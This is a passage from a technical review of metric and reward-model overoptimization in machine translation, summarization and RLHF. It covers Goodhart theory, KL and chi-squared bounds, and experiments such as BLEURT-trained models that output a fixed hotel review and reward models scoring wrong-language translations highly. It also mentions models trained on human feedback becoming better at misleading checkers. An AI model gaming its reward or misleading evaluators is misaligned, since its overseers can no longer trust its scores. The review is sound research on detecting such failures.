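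Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can also fail when errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can keep nearly all its outputs the same and produce a few with enormous errors slightly more often. With the power-law errors above, moving 1% of outputs to errors above 1,000 raises the average reward by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15. Moving only 0.01% of outputs to errors above 100,000 gives the same gain at a KL divergence of 0.002. Quality does not improve in either case. With exponential errors, either move would raise the reward by about 10, but at a KL divergence of about 10.

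This proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to raise both reward and KL divergence. They also prove that quality can rise without limit if errors are independent of quality and have light enough tails, as normally distributed errors do.

They then checked the tails of the reward distributions of two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot looked roughly normally distributed, and so did the smaller model's rewards for random tokens. It was unclear whether the larger model's rewards for random tokens were too. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. The best one was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

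Zhang, Huo and colleagues have since found gibberish with very high rewards, but ordinary training is unlikely to reach it. Heavy tails could therefore cause overoptimization in text, but there is little direct evidence for them. If quality is bounded, they can't occur in a metric such as BLEU, whose scores have a fixed maximum.

### Errors that depend on quality

If a score's errors are independent of quality, best-of-n selection may fail to raise average quality, but it can't lower it, because a better output needs a smaller error in its favour to reach a given score. Selection can lower average quality only if bad outputs are more likely than good ones to get large errors in their favour.

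El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case. At every level of quality, their scorer is right on average and its errors have the same variance, but the errors have the heaviest tails on the worst outputs. Selecting harder on the score then lowers quality without limit.

Light tails don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues describe a scorer that measures quality perfectly for unusually good or bad outputs, but adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 for outputs within one standard deviation of the average. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs that happened to receive large positive noise, so the expected quality of the top-scoring outputs falls back to the average.

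The errors of text scorers clearly aren't independent of quality. COMET barely penalizes a wrong digit, so the mistake that makes a translation worse also makes COMET overrate it. Gao and colleagues saw quality rise and then fall, which jointly normal noise can't produce, and they mainly blame extremal failures. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that reward models' errors depend on quality, since the tails they measured looked light. But they allow that Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavier tails than the public ones they tested.

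### A correlation that holds only for the original outputs

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note in *Correlated Proxies* that people choose a measure because it works on the behaviour they have seen. They therefore require only that the score has a positive correlation, r, with true quality on the outputs of a base policy, usually the model before optimization. They define reward hacking as optimization that leaves true quality below the base policy's level.

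One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars earn reward for the average speed of all vehicles. Under normal human driving, higher speeds mean shorter journeys. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast but left other drivers waiting indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation seen in normal traffic did not reveal the problem.

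Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true gain:

quality gain ≥ (1/r) × [score gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. χ² is the chi-squared divergence. Like KL divergence, it measures distance from the base policy, but it puts a much heavier penalty on outputs that the base policy rarely produces. For best-of-n without tied scores, it equals (n − 1)² / (2n − 1).

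With r = 0.5 and normally distributed scores, choosing the highest-scoring of four candidates is guaranteed to improve quality by at least 0.09 standard deviations on average. The guarantee disappears beyond n = 5, and at n = 100 the formula allows quality to fall by 7 standard deviations. The jointly normal case predicted a gain of 1.25 at n = 100, so nearly all the confidence in that prediction came from assuming that the relationship between score and quality stays the same at high scores. With r = 0.74, about what the best LLM judge reached on single segments at WMT in 2026, the guarantee lasts until n = 14.

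A text scorer can meet this theorem's main assumption, but r has to come from the current policy's outputs for the same prompt. A correlation from a benchmark that mixes strong and weak systems will usually be too high.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the measure of true quality. The base policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The drop to 9.16 is more informative because it is much larger.

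### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy could never mislead. They call a score hackable if one policy can have a higher average score than another but lower average quality. They prove that when any policy is possible, the only unhackable scores are those that rank all policies exactly as true quality does, apart from useless ones that rate every policy the same.

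Even a scorer that ranks every output correctly can fail this test. Suppose three translations have true quality 10, 6 and 0, and the scorer gives them 10, 5 and 0. A policy that always writes the middle one has an average quality of 6 and an average score of 5. A policy that writes the best one 55% of the time and the worst one 45% of the time averages 5.5 on both, so it gets a higher score than the first policy despite its lower quality. To rule this out, differences in score must be proportional to differences in quality.

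The proof assumes a finite environment, and text with a fixed vocabulary and a length limit meets that condition. However, the definition is so strict that the result implies little about real training. In the example, a policy that fully maximizes the score would always write the best translation. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

For any finite set of policies, there is a useful score that is unhackable but not equivalent to true quality, under a technical condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original theorem. Twenty finished translation systems are a finite set, but training can move a policy through a continuous range. A metric can therefore be safe for ranking those systems and still be hackable as a training target. The theorem doesn't show that any existing metric is safe for ranking.

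### What experiments should find

The theories predict different curves for true quality as optimization pushes the score up.

| True quality | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising, but less than the score | Noise unrelated to quality | The correlation on ordinary outputs predicts the gap |
| Levels off | Exponential errors, too little preference data, or quality near its maximum | See whether a better scorer finds better outputs among the same candidates |
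| Peaks, then falls back to its starting level | Heavy-tailed errors | Look for a few outputs with absurdly high scores |
| Peaks, then falls below its starting level | Errors that favour bad outputs | Look for a shared fault, such as padding, in many outputs |

The safest prediction is that the gap between score and quality will widen as selection gets stronger, because any noise in the score has this effect. The gap is evidence of exploitation only if it is larger than the original correlation between score and quality implies.

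A plateau is harder to interpret. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show how limited preference data can cause one. In their model, the quality of each response is an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ. No policy can then gain more than

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If pM is 1,000, the limit is 3.9σ, and a KL divergence above 7.6 can't raise it. Doubling the data raises it by only 4%. The model assumes that the quality of one response reveals nothing about another's, which is too pessimistic for a neural reward model. But a curve of this shape fitted their experiments closely, with a large reward model standing in for people.

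The most likely result of strong optimization against a text scorer is that quality rises and then falls, because the scorer's errors depend on quality and training changes the outputs. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that a proxy with limited information about the true goal can help an agent with constrained capabilities but can lead a sufficiently capable one to catastrophe.

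To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure quality before optimization and at several points during it, with a judge that doesn't share the scorer's errors. They also need to optimize hard enough, because if quality is still rising at best-of-16, any of the four curves could follow. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16, 3.6 for n = 100 and only 10 for n = 60,000.

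## Experiments that tuned systems against metrics

Researchers began tuning translation systems on BLEU in 2003, a year after it came out, so the effects of optimizing for a metric have a long record. Mild tuning mostly did no harm. Tuning on BLEURT, a learned metric, produced gains that professional translators confirmed, but under heavier optimization its scores no longer reflected translation quality.

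### Adjusting a few weights

The statistical translators of the early 2000s scored each candidate translation with a weighted sum:

score = λ₁h₁ + λ₂h₂ + … + λₖhₖ

Each h measures one feature, such as how fluent the text is or how well its phrases match the source. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced a way to choose the weights λ that give the best score on a metric.

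For a fixed set of candidates, the method calculates exactly how the metric changes with each weight, as Och, Thayer and Uszkoreit (2008) explain in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*. When only one weight, λ, changes, each candidate's score follows a straight line. If candidate A scores 2 + λ and candidate B scores 3 + λ/2, B has the higher score until the lines cross at λ = 2, after which A does. BLEU can change only at such crossings, so a program needs to try only one value between each pair of neighbouring crossings.

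Tuning of this kind is weak optimization, because a system might have only a dozen or so weights, and changing them can't make it write phrases it never learned. The choice of metric still mattered. People tended to prefer systems tuned on BLEU to those tuned on TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference. TER's scores had agreed well with human judgments, so this was an early sign that good agreement doesn't make a metric a good target.

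### Reinforcement learning on BLEU and ROUGE

Developers normally train neural translators to predict the next word of a human translation. This training can't use BLEU, which scores only finished text. Reinforcement learning can, because the model writes a whole translation and training then uses its BLEU score as a reward, making high-scoring translations more likely.

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) combined the two kinds of training. It used BLEU and ROUGE-2 as rewards because they were also the test metrics.

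Google also checked its gains with human raters. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of English–French models from 38.95 to 39.92 on average. For a combination of eight models, BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44 on a scale of 0 to 6. The researchers suggested that the rating may have failed to improve because they had tested only 500 sentences, because the BLEU gain was small, or because BLEU may not match what people value. They left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on production data.

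Before reinforcement learning, the neural system was 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points ahead of an older phrase-based system. At that rate, the 0.81 BLEU points added by reinforcement learning should have raised the rating by roughly 0.14. BLEU points gained through reinforcement learning therefore seem to have improved the rating less than those gained by building a better translator, though 500 sentences are too few to be sure.

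Training a summarizer on ROUGE made its summaries clearly worse. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) compared three versions of a news summarizer. Five crowd workers rated each version's summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
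| ROUGE-L as reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

One summary from the ROUGE-only version broke down into fragments such as "To lead 2,000 laps" and "And". It still scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the summary from the version without reinforcement learning. ROUGE-L doesn't measure whether the matching words form sentences. With a ROUGE-2 reward, summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

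Combining the reward with next-word prediction gave the best human ratings. Google had used a similar mixture, which may be why its translations didn't get worse. But the raters scored the summaries only on readability and relevance, so the experiment doesn't show what ROUGE training did to accuracy. Sample summaries from all three versions contain false statements.

Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, found a similar trade-off when they trained a language model to write positive continuations of film reviews. Without a KL penalty, the model easily earned a high reward, but its text became less natural.

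Better rewards helped too. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) used rewards based on question answering, and people found the resulting summaries significantly more relevant. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) combined ROUGE with rewards for including important information and for logical consistency. In a comparison on 100 samples, people rated its summaries more relevant and more readable than an earlier model's. The comparison didn't include summaries from training on ROUGE alone, so it is unclear how much the extra rewards contributed.

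### Gains without a meaningful reward

Some of the early gains in BLEU may have had little to do with using BLEU as the reward. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English system with a BLEU reward and raised its BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every output a reward of 1, the score rose from 30.31 to 30.72.

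They suggest that training had made the model's likely next words even more likely. Each step raises the probability of whichever word the model samples. If the top word has a probability of 0.6 and every word earns the same reward, the top word gains probability in 60% of steps and loses it in 40%. The losses are larger, so gains and losses initially cancel out on average, but each gain makes the model more likely to sample the same word again. In simulations with a meaningful reward, the right word overtook the others within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place.

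Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found that the reward mattered when the model had something to learn. On text like the model's training data, a BLEU reward raised the BLEU score from 34.12 to at most 34.68. When they adapted a model to a new domain, it raised the score from 20.35 to 22.62 with one sampled translation per sentence, and to 27.08 with five. A constant reward sharpened the model's output distribution more than the BLEU reward did in either of these runs, but it didn't raise the score.

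Both studies measured success in BLEU, so they don't show whether people would have liked the translations. They suggest that the fairly small number of known problems from training on BLEU is weak evidence that the metric is robust, because if a constant reward works as well as BLEU, training has barely exploited BLEU's faults.

### Universal translations

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, tuned ordinary translation models against each of six metrics, using minimum risk training every time. This method takes several candidate translations of each sentence (12 here) and shifts probability towards the ones that score higher. The table shows the English–German results when each metric reached its highest score.

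| Trained on | Training steps | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | 100 | +0.7% | +0.7% |
| COMET | 550 | +13.4% | −14.8% |
| BARTScore | 1,950 | +92.2% | −100% |
| BLEURT | 5,750 | +15.0% | −100% |

The researchers had already chosen the starting model by its BLEU score, which may be why training on BLEU brought no improvement. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how reliable BLEU would be under strong optimization.

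The model trained on BLEURT stopped translating and gave the same glowing German hotel review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and the same review with one letter capitalised for another 386. Yan and colleagues call this a universal translation because BLEURT scores it highly whatever the reference. It scored 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.90 against "a", on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. The model's output became only as varied as a set of 96 equally common sentences, whereas the human translations were nearly all different.

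BARTScore had universal translations too. After training on it, a German–English model translated many sentences as "Mallorca!" repeated over and over. This is consistent with planted-error tests, which found that BARTScore scores repetitive text too highly.

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review to the English–German training data, which contains many similar reviews, so the translation model could easily produce such text. They suspect that related data also influenced BLEURT. The result depended on the target language too, since the other metrics stayed steady or, in several cases, improved when they trained on BLEURT for translation into English.

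BLEURT's failure is surprising for a metric that uses a reference. BLEU gives zero to a translation that shares no words with the reference. BLEURT's network takes the reference as input, but the score doesn't have to depend on it.

COMET was much more robust, and training on it also improved scores from UniTE, another learned metric. But Yan and colleagues judged the results with other metrics, which they point out can't reveal a fault that all the metrics share.

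### Quality estimation as a reward

Quality-estimation metrics are the closest match to reward models. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested three of them as rewards. For each source sentence, the model generated eight translations and was trained on the one that scored highest. Training ran for 10 or 20 rounds of 1,024 sentences each.

In three of four experiments that used a version of COMET-QE as the reward, the reward kept rising while BLEURT, used as an outside check, fell. The model could exploit the fact that the reward scored some wrong translations above correct ones. For a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky, a correct English translation scored 2.84, the same translation with a list of invented drinking rules added scored 5.60, and a translation into German instead of English scored 4.58. Such errors were rare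 at first and could surge late in training, so a developer who stopped checking early might have missed them.

The worst results came from a 1.3-billion-parameter model translating among English, Ukrainian and Czech. Its average BLEURT score fell from 59.4 to 41.4, but its COMET score rose from 71.2 to 73.6, even though COMET uses reference translations and many of the model's translations were in the wrong language. The researchers suspect that COMET and COMET-QE are similar enough to share this weakness.

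They then rejected any candidate that was in the wrong language or had an implausible length. With this filter, the same model's BLEURT score rose to 65.9. Professional translators compared another model's translations from before and after filtered training. They judged the later version at least as good for 92.5% of sentences from English to Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese to English. Those figures include ties, so they don't show how often the translations improved, only that training rarely made them worse.

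Llama 2 didn't need the filter. On the same Ukrainian and Czech data, unfiltered training raised its BLEURT score by 11 points, about as much as filtered training did. A metric that is safe to use in training one model can ruin another, so it is hard to know in advance whether a metric is a safe training target.

### Human-rated gains from BLEURT

The best results for a learned metric came from using it to select translations, without further training. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence and used MBR decoding to choose one. They compared this with beam search, the standard method, which looks for a translation to which the model assigns a high probability. Professional translators marked errors in the English–German output using MQM, where a lower score is better.

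| Method | BLEU | BLEURT v0.2 | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.030 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.855 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.139 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.445 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.571 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.661 |
| Human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.388 |

The two versions of BLEURT cut the penalty by 23% and 18% compared with beam search, the only statistically significant improvements. With BLEURT v0.2, major errors from unsuitable terminology fell from 151 to 98, and major omissions from 18 to 7. BLEURT also had the lowest penalties on German–English, but beam search was already so good that there was little room for improvement.

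BLEU fell by nearly 9 points with v0.2, so researchers relying on it would have rejected the improvement. BLEU rewards the most common wording, but the professionals preferred the less predictable translations that BLEURT allowed.

BLEURT also overstated the improvement. It scored the translations it was used to select above the human translation, although the professionals gave them a penalty more than four times as large. By the professionals' ratings, selection had closed less than a third of the gap between beam search and the human translator.

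The gain also depended on the translation model. With the larger model, professionals' ratings had risen from 4.47 to 4.67 on a scale of 0 to 6. With a smaller model, the translations chosen using BLEURT scored slightly higher on BLEURT than those from beam search (70.5 against 69.7), but professionals rated them much lower (3.55 against 4.31). A weaker model produces worse candidates, and MBR also uses those candidates as its references.

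Even with the larger model, choosing the translation that scored highest on a quality-estimation metric lowered the ratings from 4.47 to 4.05 with one version of COMET-QE and to 3.44 with a newer one. Some of the chosen translations were unrelated to the source. MBR gives some protection against this because an unrelated translation won't resemble the other candidates. A quality-estimation metric scores each candidate alone, as a reward model does in best-of-n, so these poor results are a closer precedent for best-of-n than MBR's success is.

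Later tests with a stronger translator were less encouraging. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, sampled 128 translations from Gemini 1.0 Pro and had people mark errors for six language pairs. Selecting with any single metric was no better overall than greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each step. They suggest that MBR may prefer fluent but inaccurate translations. Selecting with several metrics together did help. Their languages included Hausa and Malayalam, and Gemini may have left less room for improvement, so these results don't overturn the earlier one for German, but they do show that MBR can't be assumed to improve translations.

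### Favouritism within metric families

Researchers often optimize one metric and measure with another to try to avoid fooling themselves. For example, *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) used BLEURT, which had not served as a reward, to check a combination of reinforcement learning and MBR. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) show in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* that this check fails when the metrics have similar biases, as metrics with similar training data and designs often do.

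They first tested tuning indirectly, using metrics only to select training data. From 10 million translation pairs, they picked four sets of 80,000, one at random and one each with CometKiwi, MetricX and xCOMET, and trained a copy of the same small language model on each set. Each metric scored the model trained on its own selection highest, so the learned metrics couldn't show which filter was best. Filtering probably did help, because BLEU, which wasn't used to select data, was also higher for all three filtered sets than for the random one.

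MBR decoding produced stronger distortions. On English–Chinese, using COMET to choose among 20 candidates raised the COMET score by 1.2 points but lowered chrF by 3.5 and BLEURT by 0.3. For about a third of the sentences, COMET rose while chrF fell. Choosing with BLEURT distorted COMET scores in the same direction, but less. Pombal and colleagues found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings instead of chrF, with COMET scores too high for translations chosen using COMET.

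LLM judges overrated their own selections too. Pombal and colleagues tested two on Chinese–English, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore. Higher is better in every column.

| Translations chosen by | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| COMET | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
| Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
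| InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

Each judge strongly preferred the translations it had picked to those from greedy decoding, and slightly preferred the other judge's picks to them. COMET rated both sets of picks below the greedy translations. Both judges are small by current standards, so a frontier model might be less biased, but like any noisy scorer it would still overrate some of the translations it picked.

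Kovacs and colleagues found the same bias across 14 language pairs. Selecting with CometKiwi-XXL raised the xCOMET-XXL score from 82.3 to 86.6, and selecting with MetricX-QE improved the MetricX score from 1.58 to 0.90, where lower is better. A developer who relied on these related metrics would have reported large gains, but human raters found no overall improvement from selecting with a single metric.

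Shared pretraining may be part of the cause. Yan and colleagues found that the scores of metrics built on the same pretrained network tended to move together during training. BLEURT moved most closely with BERTScore, and COMET with UniTE. This supports the prediction that scorers with a common origin make some of the same mistakes. The prediction applies to a reward model and an LLM judge that share a base model.

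### How much optimization each metric withstood

The experiments used different models, languages and quality checks, so they don't establish a single point at which optimizing a given metric starts to harm quality. The table lists the strongest optimization that did no apparent harm and any that appeared to do harm.

| Metric | No apparent harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Google's reinforcement learning; MBR with 1,000 candidates | None found, but no test pushed it very far |
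| ROUGE-L | Reinforcement learning mixed with next-word prediction | Reinforcement learning alone |
| BLEURT | MBR with 1,000 candidates from a large model | The same with a smaller model; 5,750 steps of training into German |
| COMET-QE | Repeated best-of-8 with a filter for obvious errors | Repeated best-of-8 without the filter, in most settings; best-of-1,000 |

BLEURT is the clearest example of why training against a metric is more dangerous than selecting with it. Choosing one of 1,000 candidates allows a KL divergence from the original model of at most log 1,000, or 6.9. Suppose the original model would write the hotel review for an unrelated sentence with probability e^(−100), an invented but plausible figure. The trained model wrote it 23% of the time, which would require a KL divergence of at least 22. MBR would almost never find the review among its candidates, but training could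 reach it through many small steps.

Gehrmann credits metrics that compare meaning with greatly reducing the reward hacking seen with word-matching metrics, where models produced relevant words without fluent sentences. That is fair for the early summarizers, but not for learned metrics in general. A thorough search for high-scoring translations gave better results with BLEURT than with BLEU. Under longer training, BLEURT failed far worse than BLEU ever had, though BLEU was never tested as hard.

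Tuning also exploited learned metrics in ways that could go unnoticed from scores alone. Anyone who read the output would have noticed the hotel reviews, but the BLEURT score was still rising. COMET likewise failed to detect translations into the wrong language. A drop in BLEU would have exposed the hotel reviews, but BLEU also dropped when tuning against BLEURT produced translations that professionals preferred. Researchers who had learned to dismiss such drops as BLEU's long-standing bias against unusual wording could easily have dismissed the early stages of a collapse too.

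## Experiments that trained language models against reward models

Training a language model against a reward model improves its outputs at first, but pushing the reward too high makes them worse. Tuning on BLEURT followed a similar pattern. When human judges compared the outputs, models could be optimized further against reward models than against ROUGE before quality fell. However, training on human feedback has made models better at misleading the people who check their answers, a problem with little precedent in the history of metrics.

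### ROUGE and reward models with the same judges

Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with three reward models by using each for best-of-n sampling, which selects the highest-scoring of n summaries. A language model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote up to 2,048 summaries of each Reddit post. Labelers then compared the selected summaries with those the posters had written themselves.

Quality peaked sooner with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, at a substantially lower level, and then fell much faster. ROUGE did worse even though it compares each summary with a reference, probably because the reward models were trained on human judgments of very similar summaries.

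The same team also used reinforcement learning against an earlier reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths. Light training improved the summaries. With weaker penalties, the reward model predicted further gains but labelers liked the summaries less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with labelers' preferences. By then the policy's summaries followed a template. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" and continued with three question marks, swearing and a plea for help. Most of the published examples share that summary's odd phrases and ending, but they still convey roughly what each post is about, unlike the hotel reviews that came from training on BLEURT.

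Moderate training worked well. Labelers preferred the trained 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often scorers agreed with a labeler about which of two summaries from the same model was better, before and after that model was trained on human feedback.

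| Compared with a labeler | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Larger reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Smaller reward model | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |

After training, the reward models agreed with labelers less often, and ROUGE's agreement with labelers fell to chance. Labelers also agreed with each other less often, so much of the reward models' drop probably came from the summaries being closer in quality, not from the reward models becoming less accurate. This comparison is rough because the 60.4% has a standard error of about 6 points.

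The larger reward model was also sensitive to small changes in meaning. It scored a correct summary above one that swapped the people's roles about 97% of the time. When labelers made small improvements to a summary, it scored the improved version higher 83.7% of the time, while people preferred that version 85.6% of the time. A reward model therefore need not share COMET's weakness on names and numbers, at least for summaries of under 48 tokens, where one error is a large part of the text. The larger model's main fault was a bias towards longer summaries. When the improvement made a summary shorter, it scored the better version higher only 66.0% of the time, while people preferred that version 76.2% of the time.

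### A formula for overoptimization

Because having people judge every stage of training is expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as true quality. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses to ordinary instructions, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked the large model's score.

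Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting quality to 0. The true reward R followed two formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors erode it. (This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.)

With invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n formula becomes R = d − 0.2d². Its slope, 1 − 0.4d, reaches zero at d = 2.5, where R peaks at 1.25. In general, the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β).

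| d | KL divergence | Samples needed (n) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

With these constants, nobody using best-of-n would ever see quality fall back to its starting level. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from where it started. Its true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.15, that peak is 1.55, at a KL divergence of 106.

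In the experiments, too, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve quality and to overoptimize, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. The methods looked more alike when compared at equal scores on the smaller reward model, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak quality.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. Most fitted curves aren't tested this strictly. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the starting policy, where its slope would be infinite.

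A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't give higher quality at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty keeps developers from optimizing too hard but doesn't make the reward model harder to exploit.

### Larger reward models and more data

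Larger reward models gave higher peaks, and the constants changed smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning, α barely changed with size while β fell, so a larger reward model mainly slowed the build-up of errors.

Training reward models on more comparisons also raised quality and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Four times as much data helped considerably, but going through the same data four times didn't.

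The larger policy didn't exploit the reward model faster. The 6-billion-parameter policy improved less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better. Its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The experiment compared only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence about much more capable models.

Gao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if developers split the training into k rounds and fitted a new reward model for each. If α and β stayed the same in every round and the distances were additive, the final true reward would rise by βd log k. With the constants used above for reinforcement learning, four rounds would more than double the reward at d = 10.3. They didn't test this prediction, and assuming constant α and β is optimistic if later comparisons are harder to judge.

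They found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026, based on their theory that limited preference data caps the possible gain. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then found the highest average quality that could be reached by using each smaller model to pick the best of up to 8,192 samples.

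For the smallest reward model, the proposed formula, a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality. A formula based on √M explained 80.3%, and one based on M itself explained 57.1%. A formula based on log M, without the square root, explained 99.0%, and a statistical test couldn't distinguish it from the proposed formula for this reward model. The evidence that quality grows slowly with M is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root. Under the proposed formula, going from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about three quarters as much quality as going from 600 to 1,200.

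The pattern also held when random noise flipped about a third of the labels, though the fit was looser. But every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the benefit may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also approximated reinforcement learning by giving more weight to high-scoring responses among those already sampled, instead of training a policy.

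The theory implies that more data justifies only slightly more optimization. The limit on KL divergence should grow with log M, so ten times as many comparisons would raise it by about 2.3.

### What the artificial judge leaves out

One of Gao and colleagues' examples shows both the value and the limits of an artificial judge. A small reward model picked the best of n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

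| Samples | Chosen answer | Small reward model | Large reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A claim about potholes | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The large reward model's scores showed that the tornado answer was a mistake. But the model also scored the pothole answer above the sponge answer, which few people would do, and that choice counts as an improvement in the experiment.

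An artificial judge measures only how far one reward model departs from another. It can't reveal errors that the two share, and Gao and colleagues note that reward models' errors may be substantially correlated. It also misses the gap between what annotators choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The labels in their experiments were also perfectly consistent, unlike human labels.

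Stiennon and colleagues also found the rise and fall with human judges, so it is not an artefact of this method. The exact formulas have much less support from human judgements. If human judges share some of the reward model's weaknesses, the measured peak would come later than the true one.

### Training on preferences without a separate reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that quality still rises and then falls.

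They tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC. All three increase the implicit reward of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. If z is the preferred response's lead, their losses are:

- DPO: −log σ(z)
- IPO: (z − 1)²
- SLiC: max(0, 1 − z)

At z = 5, these are 0.007, 16 and 0. DPO's loss always falls a little as the lead grows, while IPO's loss pulls a lead above 1 back towards 1.

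Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data, with seven settings of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. For all three methods, the models' win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Loosely constrained models often did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization when trained with IPO.

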